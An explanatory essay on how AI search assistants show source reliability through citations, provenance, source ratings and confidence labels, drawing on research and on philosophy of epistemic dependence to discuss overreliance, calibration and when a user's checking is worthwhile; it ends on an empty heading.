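# How AI assistants should signal source reliability without becoming the sole arbiter

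## What reliability signals are, and what it means to be the sole arbiter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the AI features inside Google's search engine, answer questions in prose after searching the web. Researchers also call them answer engines or generative search engines. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text and can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. So most assistants add reliability signals, which are meant to show how far a reader can trust the answer. These include numbered links, publishers' logos, quoted passages and sometimes a label such as "high confidence". The signals matter more as assistants take over the work of deciding which search results to believe, which readers used to do themselves.

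### From a question to a cited answer

When a dog owner planning a trip asks an assistant how long after a first rabies vaccination her dog may cross the border, a language model probably first rewrites her question as one or more search queries. Google calls its version of this step query fan-out. Its guide for website owners gives the example of a question about fixing a weedy lawn, for which the system may search at the same time for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may send narrower queries after the first results come back. It may also use stored details about the user, so that someone who once mentioned being vegan gets a search for vegan restaurants. Two people who type the same question can therefore get answers based on different pages.

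A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query, and the assistant typically takes those at the top. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes one common design, in which the system summarises each page and the language model then writes its answer from the summaries, citing the pages. The source material has therefore been rewritten twice before the user reads it. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter route, in which the model receives the question, the retrieved sources and an instruction to answer from them.

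Ideally every sentence has at least one citation, but some have none. A few designs also display a confidence level. The dog owner sees one line, "Your dog may travel 21 days after its first rabies vaccination", and a small number that links to a web page. She does not see the queries, the summaries or the pages the assistant passed over.

### Three questions about one cited claim

She could now ask whether the web page is a good source on this subject, whether it says what the answer attributes to it, and whether the answer is right. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose 21 days is the correct rule.

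- The answer gives 21 days and cites a holiday blog, whose author did write 21 days. The source is poor. The citation is accurate and the answer is right, but the owner has no good reason to believe the blogger.
- The answer gives 21 days and cites the agriculture ministry's page on tapeworm treatment, which never mentions rabies. The ministry is a good source and the answer is right. The fault is one of fidelity, the match between the cited page and the claim.
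- The ministry's page on rabies still shows an old rule of 30 days, and the assistant reports it accurately. The owner gets a wrong answer from a good source, with a citation that passes inspection.

Real citations also often fail on source type or on fidelity, but not both. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search and scored 761,495 of the resulting citations. They scored whether the type of source suited the subject, so a personal blog could pass on a cooking question and fail on a medical one, and they scored fidelity separately. A third score flagged pages whose purpose clashed with the question, such as a promotional page cited for a factual answer. An LLM did the scoring, and the researchers checked samples of its work against human annotators. Of all the citations, 22.2 percent failed only on fidelity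 and 19.8 percent failed only on source type. Nearly three quarters of the citations that failed on fidelity passed the other two checks, and the same was true of those that failed on source type, so a reader or auditor who runs only one check will miss many failures.

None of those scores measures whether the answer is right, which was the dog owner's last question. Researchers often leave this out on purpose. Raters following the instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and judge only whether the response represents it accurately. That is a sensible division of the research, but a high score doesn't show that the answer is true. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong answer may correctly cite a document that contains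 false information.

A reader can't assume that a good answer comes from a good source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports on a government-funded service meant to answer citizens' questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Before the launch, expert reviewers read a set of the service's web-search answers and objected to a source in over a third of them, nearly always because the source was unreliable or irrelevant. Some of those answers were still fluent and on topic.

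### The four signals

A citation is a link or reference attached to an answer or to one of its sentences. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines it as a reference to a web address that the platform identifies as supporting the response. Under that definition, a citation is the platform's claim that a source supports the response, and that claim may be false.

Provenance is the traceable path from a claim in the answer to the passage, document and author it came from. It requires more than a citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, states this, and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in producing the answer. That may not matter to readers who only want to confirm the fact, but it misleads those who want to know why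 the assistant gave that answer, and they can't tell from the screen that this has happened.

A source rating is a judgment of how reliable a source is. It may come from a model, an organisation or a crowd of users, and it doesn't assess whether an assistant's answer represents the source accurately.

A confidence display uses words, numbers or colours to show the assistant's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It is the only one of the four signals that directly addresses whether the answer is true, and readers disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight AI chatbot users mock-ups with labels like "high confidence" and percentages like 85%. Some took the percentage as the chance that the response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate or that rested on the cited source, and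 several switched between these readings during a single interview.

### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

In this literature, trust is an attitude, a user's reported belief that an answer or an assistant is reliable. Reliance is behaviour, which experimenters usually measure by whether the user's final answer matches the assistant's. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, takes this distinction from Lee and See's earlier work on automation. Trust and reliance often occur together, but people can follow advice they half distrust because they are in a hurry or have nothing better to go on.

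Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Older research on automation called these misuse and disuse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how people feel about it, and is seldom intentional. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

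A user who accepts everything never underrelies, and a user who rejects everything never overrelies. Neither is using judgment. For that reason researchers look at discrimination, how much more often a user accepts right answers than wrong ones:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 72 of the right answers (90 percent) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50 percent), so her discrimination is 40 points. The company then adds citations under every answer. Now she accepts 76 of the right answers (95 percent) and 17 of the wrong ones (85 percent), so her discrimination drops to 10 points. But she trusts the assistant more and uses it more, and the change would look like a success in a satisfaction survey.

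Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that measured this kind of behaviour. They conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They use "appropriate reliance" to mean roughly what discrimination means here, except that users must also act on the difference they see.

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answer is right. The term applies both to models, whose confidence software can read or display, and to users, whose confidence researchers have to ask about. It is easy to confuse with discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who knows that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and gives each answer an 80 percent chance, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Models have this problem too.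 *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with well-calibrated confidence that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5 percent by withholding low-confidence answers, the model also has to withhold 52 percent of its right answers.

Raising a user's trust makes their calibration worse if they were already too confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

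### When an assistant becomes the sole arbiter

Search engines have always had some power over what people read. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) traces their development from compiling sources that match a query, to recommending a single source, to extracting an answer from that source, and notes that users seem to prefer direct answers. Assistants go a step further and write one text from several sources.

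An assistant is the sole arbiter of a question when it controls three steps and the reader has no practical outside check. It selects the sources, rates them by deciding which to believe and how much weight to give each, and combines them into one answer.

A search engine that returns a page of ranked links has the first power and part of the second, because it decides which pages appear and in what order. Google describes its AI features as rooted in the same ranking systems. But a page of links leaves users to judge the sources themselves. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can see whether separate sources agree, and can see domains and publishers, so they can trust the Library of Congress more than a site they have never heard of. It also notes that combining information from several pages is slow, and that people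 often have to click through several to find one fact.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, give an example of what users lose when a single answer replaces a list of search results. A tenant asks who can help her avoid eviction. The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory firms. A list would show her these different kinds of organisation, whereas a synthesised answer may draw on any mixture of them without showing her the range. Shah and Bender were writing about proposals for search built on language models before ChatGPT came out, and some of their technical objections are specific to that time. But even if every sentence in the answer now has a link, the tenant still doesn't see the range of organisations.

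AI assistants now rate sources for a practical reason. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) explains that a language model reads the retrieved pages and the user no longer inspects them directly, so an unreliable but well-presented page can slip into the answer unless the system assesses it. An assistant that did not rate its sources would be worse, but the judgment has still moved from the user to the assistant. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes this as a transfer of epistemic agency, meaning that users hand over the work of deciding whom to believe. The argument can make the older habit sound more diligent than it was, since many people clicked the first link and stopped, though they could at least see that there were other links.

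Citations supply only part of the outside check. A reader who opens one can check whether the answer represents it accurately, but she still sees only the sources the assistant selected. The referendum service never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source, and readers could not have discovered this by opening the citations. The list of sources can also make an answer look more broadly sourced than it is. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited Reddit and Quora in 7 to 8 percent of queries yet drew 22.1 percent less content from social platforms than from other sources. OpenAI advises users to open the cited source, see whether it supports the answer, look at its date, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. That last step may mean going beyond the assistant's selection.

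The same product can be the sole arbiter for one reader and a first draft for another, depending on whether the reader is able to check its answers. Venkit and colleagues watched 21 people with technical expertise use three answer engines, and one participant noticed that an answer had taken the side implied by her question, although the cited sources discussed both. Many people with a health question could not catch a similar problem, because they lack the medical knowledge to verify what they read.

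Signals are supposed to keep more readers in the second position. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues said a confidence display would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked, so she would not need to. If people mostly use signals as he would, they will accept fewer wrong answers and still accept the right ones. If they mostly use them as she would, the signal will replace the check it was meant to prompt, and people will accept more answers, right or wrong.

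## When it is reasonable to depend on an informant

People learn most of what they know by taking someone's word for it, so a user who sees "high confidence" and skips the check isn't necessarily making a mistake. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when it is reasonable to trust an informant, but they mostly had human experts in mind. Their arguments need to be re-examined when the informant is an assistant that has read the experts on the user's behalf.

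### Why nobody can check everything

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. These beliefs are examples of epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone else for a belief whose grounds one doesn't have or can't check.

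Hardwig describes dependence on an informant using two people, A and B. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some claim. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has studied the subject for years, and they add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society discovered more. Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

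He concludes that a patient who reads up on his illness and diagnoses himself is less rational than one who defers to a doctor, so being rational sometimes means "refusing to think for oneself". The patient can ask other doctors about his own, but then he depends on them too. He may still refuse to defer if he has reason to think the doctor is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

Hardwig also requires the chain of appeals to end with someone who has the evidence. The chain is sound when the dog owner from the previous section relies on an assistant, which relies on a ministry's web page, which rests on the work of the ministry's vets. If the assistant relies instead on a holiday blogger who copied the figure from another chatbot, there may be nobody at the end of the chain who knew the rule. Both answers look the same on the screen, so she can only tell them apart if she knows their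 provenance.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig concedes that a layperson often has no rational way to settle a dispute between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He asks how a novice could have good grounds for trusting one of two rival experts without becoming an expert, and examines five kinds of evidence.

- **Arguments.** A novice usually can't judge technical claims, but she can watch a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more.
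- **Agreement.** She can find out how many other experts take each side.
- **Appraisals.** She can look at what qualified people think of the two experts, including the degrees and licences they have awarded.
- **Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and in 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors.
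- **Track records.** An ordinary person can't predict a solar eclipse, but on the day she can see whether the astronomer was right. Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence.

Agreement is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose that expert X asserts a claim H, and then Y asserts it too. Goldman uses probability theory to work out how much the two assertions together should move the novice:

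weight of both = [P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]

Suppose X asserts H 90 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. The first bracket is then 9, and a novice who started at even odds should now be 90 percent sure. If Y is just as good and reached the view independently, the second bracket is also 9, and she should be about 99 percent sure. If Y simply repeats X, the second bracket is 1 and she should stay at 90 percent, even if fifty more people repeat it. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Similarly, if five pages cited under an answer all rewrote the same press release, they support the answer little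 more than one of them would.

### What is left when one assistant reports all the experts

Goldman's novice can hear the experts separately, but a user who asks an assistant reads them all in one voice. This weakens the debate test most, because the assistant selects which objections and replies to report and writes up both sides with equal fluency. Goldman distrusts fluency even in human experts, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. In an assistant's answer, the fluency comes from the assistant and has no connection with either expert.

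Counting experts also becomes harder. An assistant may say that most vets agree, but the reader can't see how many vets' opinions it found or whether the vets formed them independently. Asking the same assistant again doesn't provide a second independent source, and another assistant may have drawn on the same pages.

The dog owner can still use credentials and interests to judge reliability if the answer names its sources. She can look up whether an author is a vet, or notice that a page recommending a blood test belongs to a company that sells it. A label such as "trusted source" is a poor substitute because it gives her the assistant's verdict instead of the evidence. Goldman also worries about biases that run through a whole field, because every expert a novice consults may share them. A bias in how an assistant selects sources would be just as hard to spot, because it would affect every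 expert the dog owner reads about through that assistant.

When an answer blends several sources, the user can't easily credit any one of them with a good result, but she can keep track of how often the assistant is right. She will find out at the border whether 21 days was correct. She can also test recipes and software fixes by trying them, but no individual user ever learns whether a supplement lowers the risk of cancer. For questions like that, somebody else has to test the assistant and publish the results, and the user then has to decide whether to trust the tester. Companies also replace the models behind their products, so a good record from last year may belong to a different system.

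### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, argues that once someone judges that an authority is more likely than she is to get the truth on some question, its testimony should replace her own reasons for and against, not be weighed alongside them. Zagzebski calls this pre-emption, a term she takes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. The replaced reasons still count towards other beliefs. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of that name, notes that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so nothing in her view seems to exclude an assistant that a user has good grounds to think knows better than she does.

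If a driver's hunches at forks in the road are right 60 percent of the time, her GPS is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the two will disagree at 41 percent of forks. The GPS will be right in about 93 percent of those disagreements. If she overrules it whenever her hunch feels strong, she will mostly make things worse, unless her strong hunches are much more accurate than her ordinary ones.

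Critics reply that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice when an authority goes badly wrong. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this objection using experts who exploit the people who defer to them. *Preemptive Authority* addresses the related problem of experts who say outrageous things. It defends Zagzebski's view by arguing that the view still allows laypeople to reject some outrageous judgments. The view does not allow them to reject all such judgments, which the paper counts as an advantage because some of them are true.

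That defence is at least partly right, since a user needs a reason to treat the assistant as an authority on the question, and an absurd answer is evidence that it isn't one. But the defence helps least with plausible errors, which language models make most easily. A user who half remembers her vet saying 30 days has a reason to doubt the assistant's fluent answer of 21, and under pre-emption she would discard that reason. She would do better to treat the conflict as a reason to look further. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds the thesis especially problematic when the two parties already agree. If her vet had also said 21 days, it would be odd for her to discard the vet's word and base her belief on the assistant's alone.

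Baril raises a different doubt, which is that understanding one's own reasons on moral and religious matters may be part of living well, so a person could reasonably decline to defer even to a better judge. The same might be true of how to vote in a referendum, but not of rabies rules.

### Vigilance without distrust

Zagzebski's view concerns what a person should do once she has accepted an authority, while psychologists ask how people decide whom to accept. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they casually watch where others are going and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or angry. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and ordinary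 trust depends on it.

People direct some of this vigilance at the source, asking whether a speaker is competent and means well. Ideally they would judge this afresh for each topic and occasion, but that takes effort, so they often rely on a general impression. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with no time limit. An assistant gives people less to go on than a person does, because it has no face and its tone doesn't show how reliable it is. They can then carry a general impression formed on easy questions over to hard ones.

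People also check the content of what they are told. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so they can notice a contradiction with little extra effort. Someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice a problem, because she knows how long medical training takes. This check can also catch an assistant's errors, but only for people who already know something about the subject, and people mostly ask about things they don't know.

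Sperber and colleagues also point out that confidence in a source should fall as the chain of people relaying its message gets longer. An answer written from summaries is two retellings away from the original page. If each retelling preserves a claim 95 percent of the time, the answer preserves it about 90 percent of the time.

In 2010 the same authors described Google as an "epistemic assessment engine", because its ranking implicitly grades web pages. They thought people relied on it only tentatively, looking first at the top results and then judging the pages for themselves. When people get a finished answer instead, they are no longer naturally prompted to judge the pages.

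### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and a simple rule captures the trade-off. Check when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. The rule assumes that a reader who finds the error avoids the whole loss, and that checking never leads her to reject a right answer.

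Suppose a wrong answer would cost a user $20, checking takes 30 cents' worth of her time, and a check reveals 60 percent of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if the assistant is wrong more than 2.5 percent of the time. At an error rate of 5 percent, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 = $0.60 on average, but at 1 percent it saves only $0.12, which is less than the 30 cents it takes.

So users have good reason to check a better assistant less, which can lead them to act on more wrong answers. At an error rate of 3 percent, a user checks every answer, misses 40 percent of the errors, and acts on a wrong answer 1.2 percent of the time. When the company reduces the error rate to 2 percent, she stops checking and acts on a wrong answer 2 percent of the time. She is still better off, because her average cost per answer, counting both checks and losses, falls from 54 cents to 40.

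High stakes can make checking worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, checking is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $50, as it easily could with a dog stuck at the border or a question about medication. A habit of not checking makes sense for trivia but can do harm in cases like these.

Reliability signals can change different parts of this sum. A link to the source reduces c, and a quoted passage reduces it further. The value of d depends on the kind of error, since opening a citation can show that the assistant misreported the page but usually not that the page is outdated. A confidence display should help her estimate p. If an assistant is wrong 1 percent of the time overall, and a warning label marks the tenth of its answers where the error rate is 6 percent, checking a marked answer saves $0.72 on average, so she can check those and leave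 the rest alone. A "high confidence" label on every answer doesn't help her choose which ones to check, and it may lead her to underestimate p.

People also misjudge p for reasons unrelated to labels. Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automated systems call it automation complacency when someone monitors a usually reliable system less closely than its actual error rate warrants. It tends to occur when other tasks compete for the person's attention. By this standard, the reader who ignores a 1 percent error rate on a $20 question isn't complacent, but she would be if she did the same when the rate was 5 percent or her health was at stake.

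Experience may not correct her, because although some errors show up without a check, as when a recipe fails, many don't. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time and she checks one answer in ten. If d is 0.6, her checks will find an error about once in 333 answers, and there is a 74 percent chance that they find none in the first hundred. If she takes this as a sign that the assistant is reliable, she will check less and find even fewer errors.

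In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) use an experiment with citations to test an idea they credit to the philosopher Annette Baier, that trust is the opposite of monitoring. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves him alone with the car. On this view, researchers can measure trust by recording how often people open the links. The idea does not fit the crowded street well, where people trust one another and keep watching. The checking rule also suggests reading such counts with caution, because someone who leaves a link unopened may believe that the answer is right, or may not care enough about the question to spend the 30 cents.

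### Errors that everyone shares

The checking rule counts only the reader's own loss. If she finds an error and reports it, and the company fixes it, everyone who asks the same question later benefits. A check that isn't worth 30 cents to her might be worth far more to all of them together, so people who each decide sensibly can still check too little as a group.

Relying on one source can also make a group less accurate, even when it makes each member more accurate. If 101 readers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has looked into it independently and has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why: the individual errors mostly cancel out. If all 101 instead copy one assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, each reader is much more accurate, but the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time,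 about five times as often as before. The same happens if only 51 readers copy the assistant, because they are already a majority.

Real readers, however, are rarely independent. They read the same newspapers and click the same top search result, and Goldman notes that experts in one field often take their views from the same few people. Suppose the example changes so that on one question in five a popular but mistaken web page misleads most readers, leaving each with only a 30 percent chance of being right. On the other questions each has a 67.5 percent chance, which keeps the average at 60 percent. The majority now gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80 percent of the time. These readers would do better as a group by copying the assistant. In this version of the example, copying helps when readers were already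 going wrong together on more than one question in ten, and hurts otherwise. An assistant that takes its answer from the same popular page will repeat the mistake.

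## How citations, provenance and confidence are produced and displayed

The effort needed to check an answer depends on how the assistant attaches citations, how it estimates confidence, and how much of each it shows.

### How a citation gets attached

An assistant can cite sources as it writes, or write first and look for sources afterwards. To cite as it writes, the model receives a prompt containing the question, numbered passages from the retrieved pages, and an instruction to put the right number after each claim. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It generates citation numbers the same way, with no separate step that compares the sentence with the passage. For example, after writing "21 days after its first rabies vaccination", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a full stop and the marker that opens a citation,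 and the software picks one of the more likely ones.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what leads a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to cite a document. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. This suggests how a model could cite a document that didn't supply its answer, although the study used only one-fact questions and larger models may work differently.

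Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife for the claim that Berlin is the capital, because the page contains the word Berlin. The link is real and the claim is true, but the page doesn't support it. They use the term post-rationalisation for citations that a model attaches to an answer it already had. A page cited this way may still support the claim. In their experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalised.

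When the assistant writes an answer before finding sources, the software splits the answer into claims, searches for a passage similar to each one, and tests whether the passage supports the claim. The test is often a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The software then links to the passages that pass. A similar passage may not support the claim. "Dogs may travel 30 days after vaccination" closely resembles the same sentence with 21 days, and the link is wrong if the test misses the difference. Because the search looks for agreement, it may well find a page that repeats a false answer. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since a source found afterwards played no part in producing the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that traces sources from signals inside the model, such as which passages it gave weight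 to while writing. This comes closer to provenance but takes extra computation.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off. On a collection of factual claims, the best method that cited while writing scored 94 percent for correctness but supplied only 27 percent of the citations it should have. Citing afterwards supplied 74 percent, with a correctness score of 75 percent. Across all the tests, human raters found every claim properly backed in 78 percent of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of those with citations added during writing. Most of these figures come from the same small model that van Dort and Heuss studied, so they are better evidence of the trade-off than of error rates in current products.

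A designer can also require the model to quote the passage it relies on. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that they support the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 clinical questions, along with relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3 and 75.6 percent. An LLM judged support from only the question, the claim and the quotations, which is all a reader has without opening the source.

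Nearly all of Opus 5's remaining quotations supported part of the claim. For example, a claim might give both a starting dose and a date for the next blood test, while the quotation covers only the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 percent, so in most cases the sections contained the evidence but the model had quoted too little of it.

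### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's own statement of how sure it is. An assistant that searches the web could also count how many of its sources agree, which none of the 27 methods does.

A model generates token probabilities with every answer, but they measure how likely the wording is. A model might give "21 days" a probability of 55 percent and "three weeks" 35 percent. Neither figure is its estimate that the rule is 21 days, because both phrases mean the same thing. *Certainty robustness* (2026) adds that a high probability reflects what sounds plausible given the training data, not verified fact. If the retrieved page gives 21 days, a high probability may show only that the model is copying the page, which could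 be out of date. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a method called P(True), which avoids the wording problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading off the probability of "true".

A simpler method, used in the same paper, is to show the model the question and its proposed answer and ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The model generates this score as it does any other text, so the score isn't a direct measurement of its certainty. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for a percentage state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

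Larger models also have trouble with this. Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models with a standard measure:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so unjustified certainty carries a large penalty. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy.

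Some methods combine the two kinds of evidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one in which the model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and software reads the probability of every digit, not just the printed one. A 9 stands for 95 percent and a 5 for 55 percent. If the model puts 60 percent of its probability on 9 and 40 percent on 5, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 79 percent, compared with 95 percent from the printed digit alone.

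Software can estimate confidence by measuring how often a model's answers agree. It sends the model the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the replies, and groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. If eight of the ten answers give 21 days, the confidence is 80 percent. This score measures how stable the answer is. Guesses tend to vary, so the method can catch invented answers, but it misses errors that recur every time. If all ten prompts contain the same outdated page, all ten answers may give the old rule.

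Agreement among sources is the only one of these estimates that uses evidence from outside the model. If nine of ten retrieved pages give 21 days, their agreement is weak evidence, by Goldman's argument, if the pages copied one another. The assistant's search can also produce the agreement, since a query that contains "21 days" tends to return pages that contain it too.

None of these figures is the chance that an answer is right until someone has checked past figures against how often the answers were correct. If a company finds that only 150 of 200 answers scored at 90 percent were correct, it should display 75 percent for that score. Even then, the correction may hold only for similar questions. A correction based on trivia questions could badly mislead people who ask about medicines.

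### What to put on the screen

Designers also have to decide how much text each signal covers. One label for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence is doubtful, and confidence in the whole answer can be much lower than confidence in each claim. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent. Similarly, a citation at the end of a paragraph leaves the reader to work out which claims it covers. A link on each sentence is more precise, and a quoted passage more precise still, but both take up space.

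References inside the text are easy to find but can clutter it, while a sidebar or a collapsed list keeps the answer readable but makes the sources easier to ignore. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined nine assistants in July 2025. All nine put some references inside the text, six also used a sidebar, and five used a footer. Seven showed more detail when the user hovered over a reference.

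Facts about a source can help a reader judge it without opening it. A date might have warned the dog owner that the ministry's page was old. The kind of source and who paid for it also matter. Software can often read site names and dates easily, but a funding statement may be deep in an article. Independence is harder to establish, because software would have to check whether different pages share an origin.

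When sources disagree, the assistant can follow one without saying so, blend them into a vague compromise, say that they differ, or set them side by side. A side-by-side display gives the reader the most information, but it can also make a fringe view look as well supported as the mainstream one.

An assistant can express confidence in words, as a percentage or by highlighting, and in each case the reader needs to know what is being measured. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested a writing tool that underlined quotations in green, yellow or red. The colours showed a "confidence score" that measured only how closely a quotation matched the source document, so a false statement copied word for word would be green. Within that limit, the warnings were usually right. Of 1,340 quotations, the tool marked 84 yellow or red, and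 the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were faulty.

The 26 media professionals in the study hovered over citations about six times as often with the colours as without them, mostly over the new underlines. They did not open significantly more sources, but they trusted the system more. One said that seeing a 100 percent score raised their trust.

A signal can also appear before or after the user has formed a view. A reader who sees "high confidence" first may read the answer less critically. An interface could instead ask for her view before showing its answer or its confidence. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for features that make people stop and think before accepting an answer. These features slow people down, though, and someone who asks about rabies rules because she doesn't know them may have no view to give.

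### One health answer, three displays

Suppose a 70-year-old man asks whether magnesium tablets will stop the leg cramps that wake him at night. The answers and sources in this example are invented.

If the assistant provides only links, he reads "Magnesium tablets can reduce night-time leg cramps", followed by links to a medical journal and a pharmacy chain. He can see who published the pages, and he may notice that the pharmacy sells the tablets. To find out whether either page supports the sentence, he has to open it and look for the relevant passage. Checking the journal article might take ten minutes, or the article might be behind a paywall. A "high confidence" label wouldn't help him much, since it could come from ten repeated answers that all relied on the same article.

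A second design adds a quotation from the journal, "Women taking magnesium reported three cramps a week, down from five", and describes the source as a 2014 trial in 94 pregnant women, paid for by a tablet maker. He can now tell without opening the article that the trial included nobody like him and that the sponsor had an interest in the result. But he would have to open it to find out what happened to the women who took a placebo. If their cramps also fell from five a week to three, the quotation is accurate but the trial gives no reason to take magnesium.

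A third design shows him that the sources disagree. The 2014 trial found fewer cramps in pregnant women, while a 2021 review of five trials in older adults found no difference between magnesium and a placebo. Only this display shows him that there is evidence about people his age, and it gives him a good reason to save his money. He still can't check how the assistant chose these two sources. If twenty studies support the review's finding and only one supports the trial's, showing one of each makes the evidence look evenly split.

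### PaperTrail: matching claims to evidence

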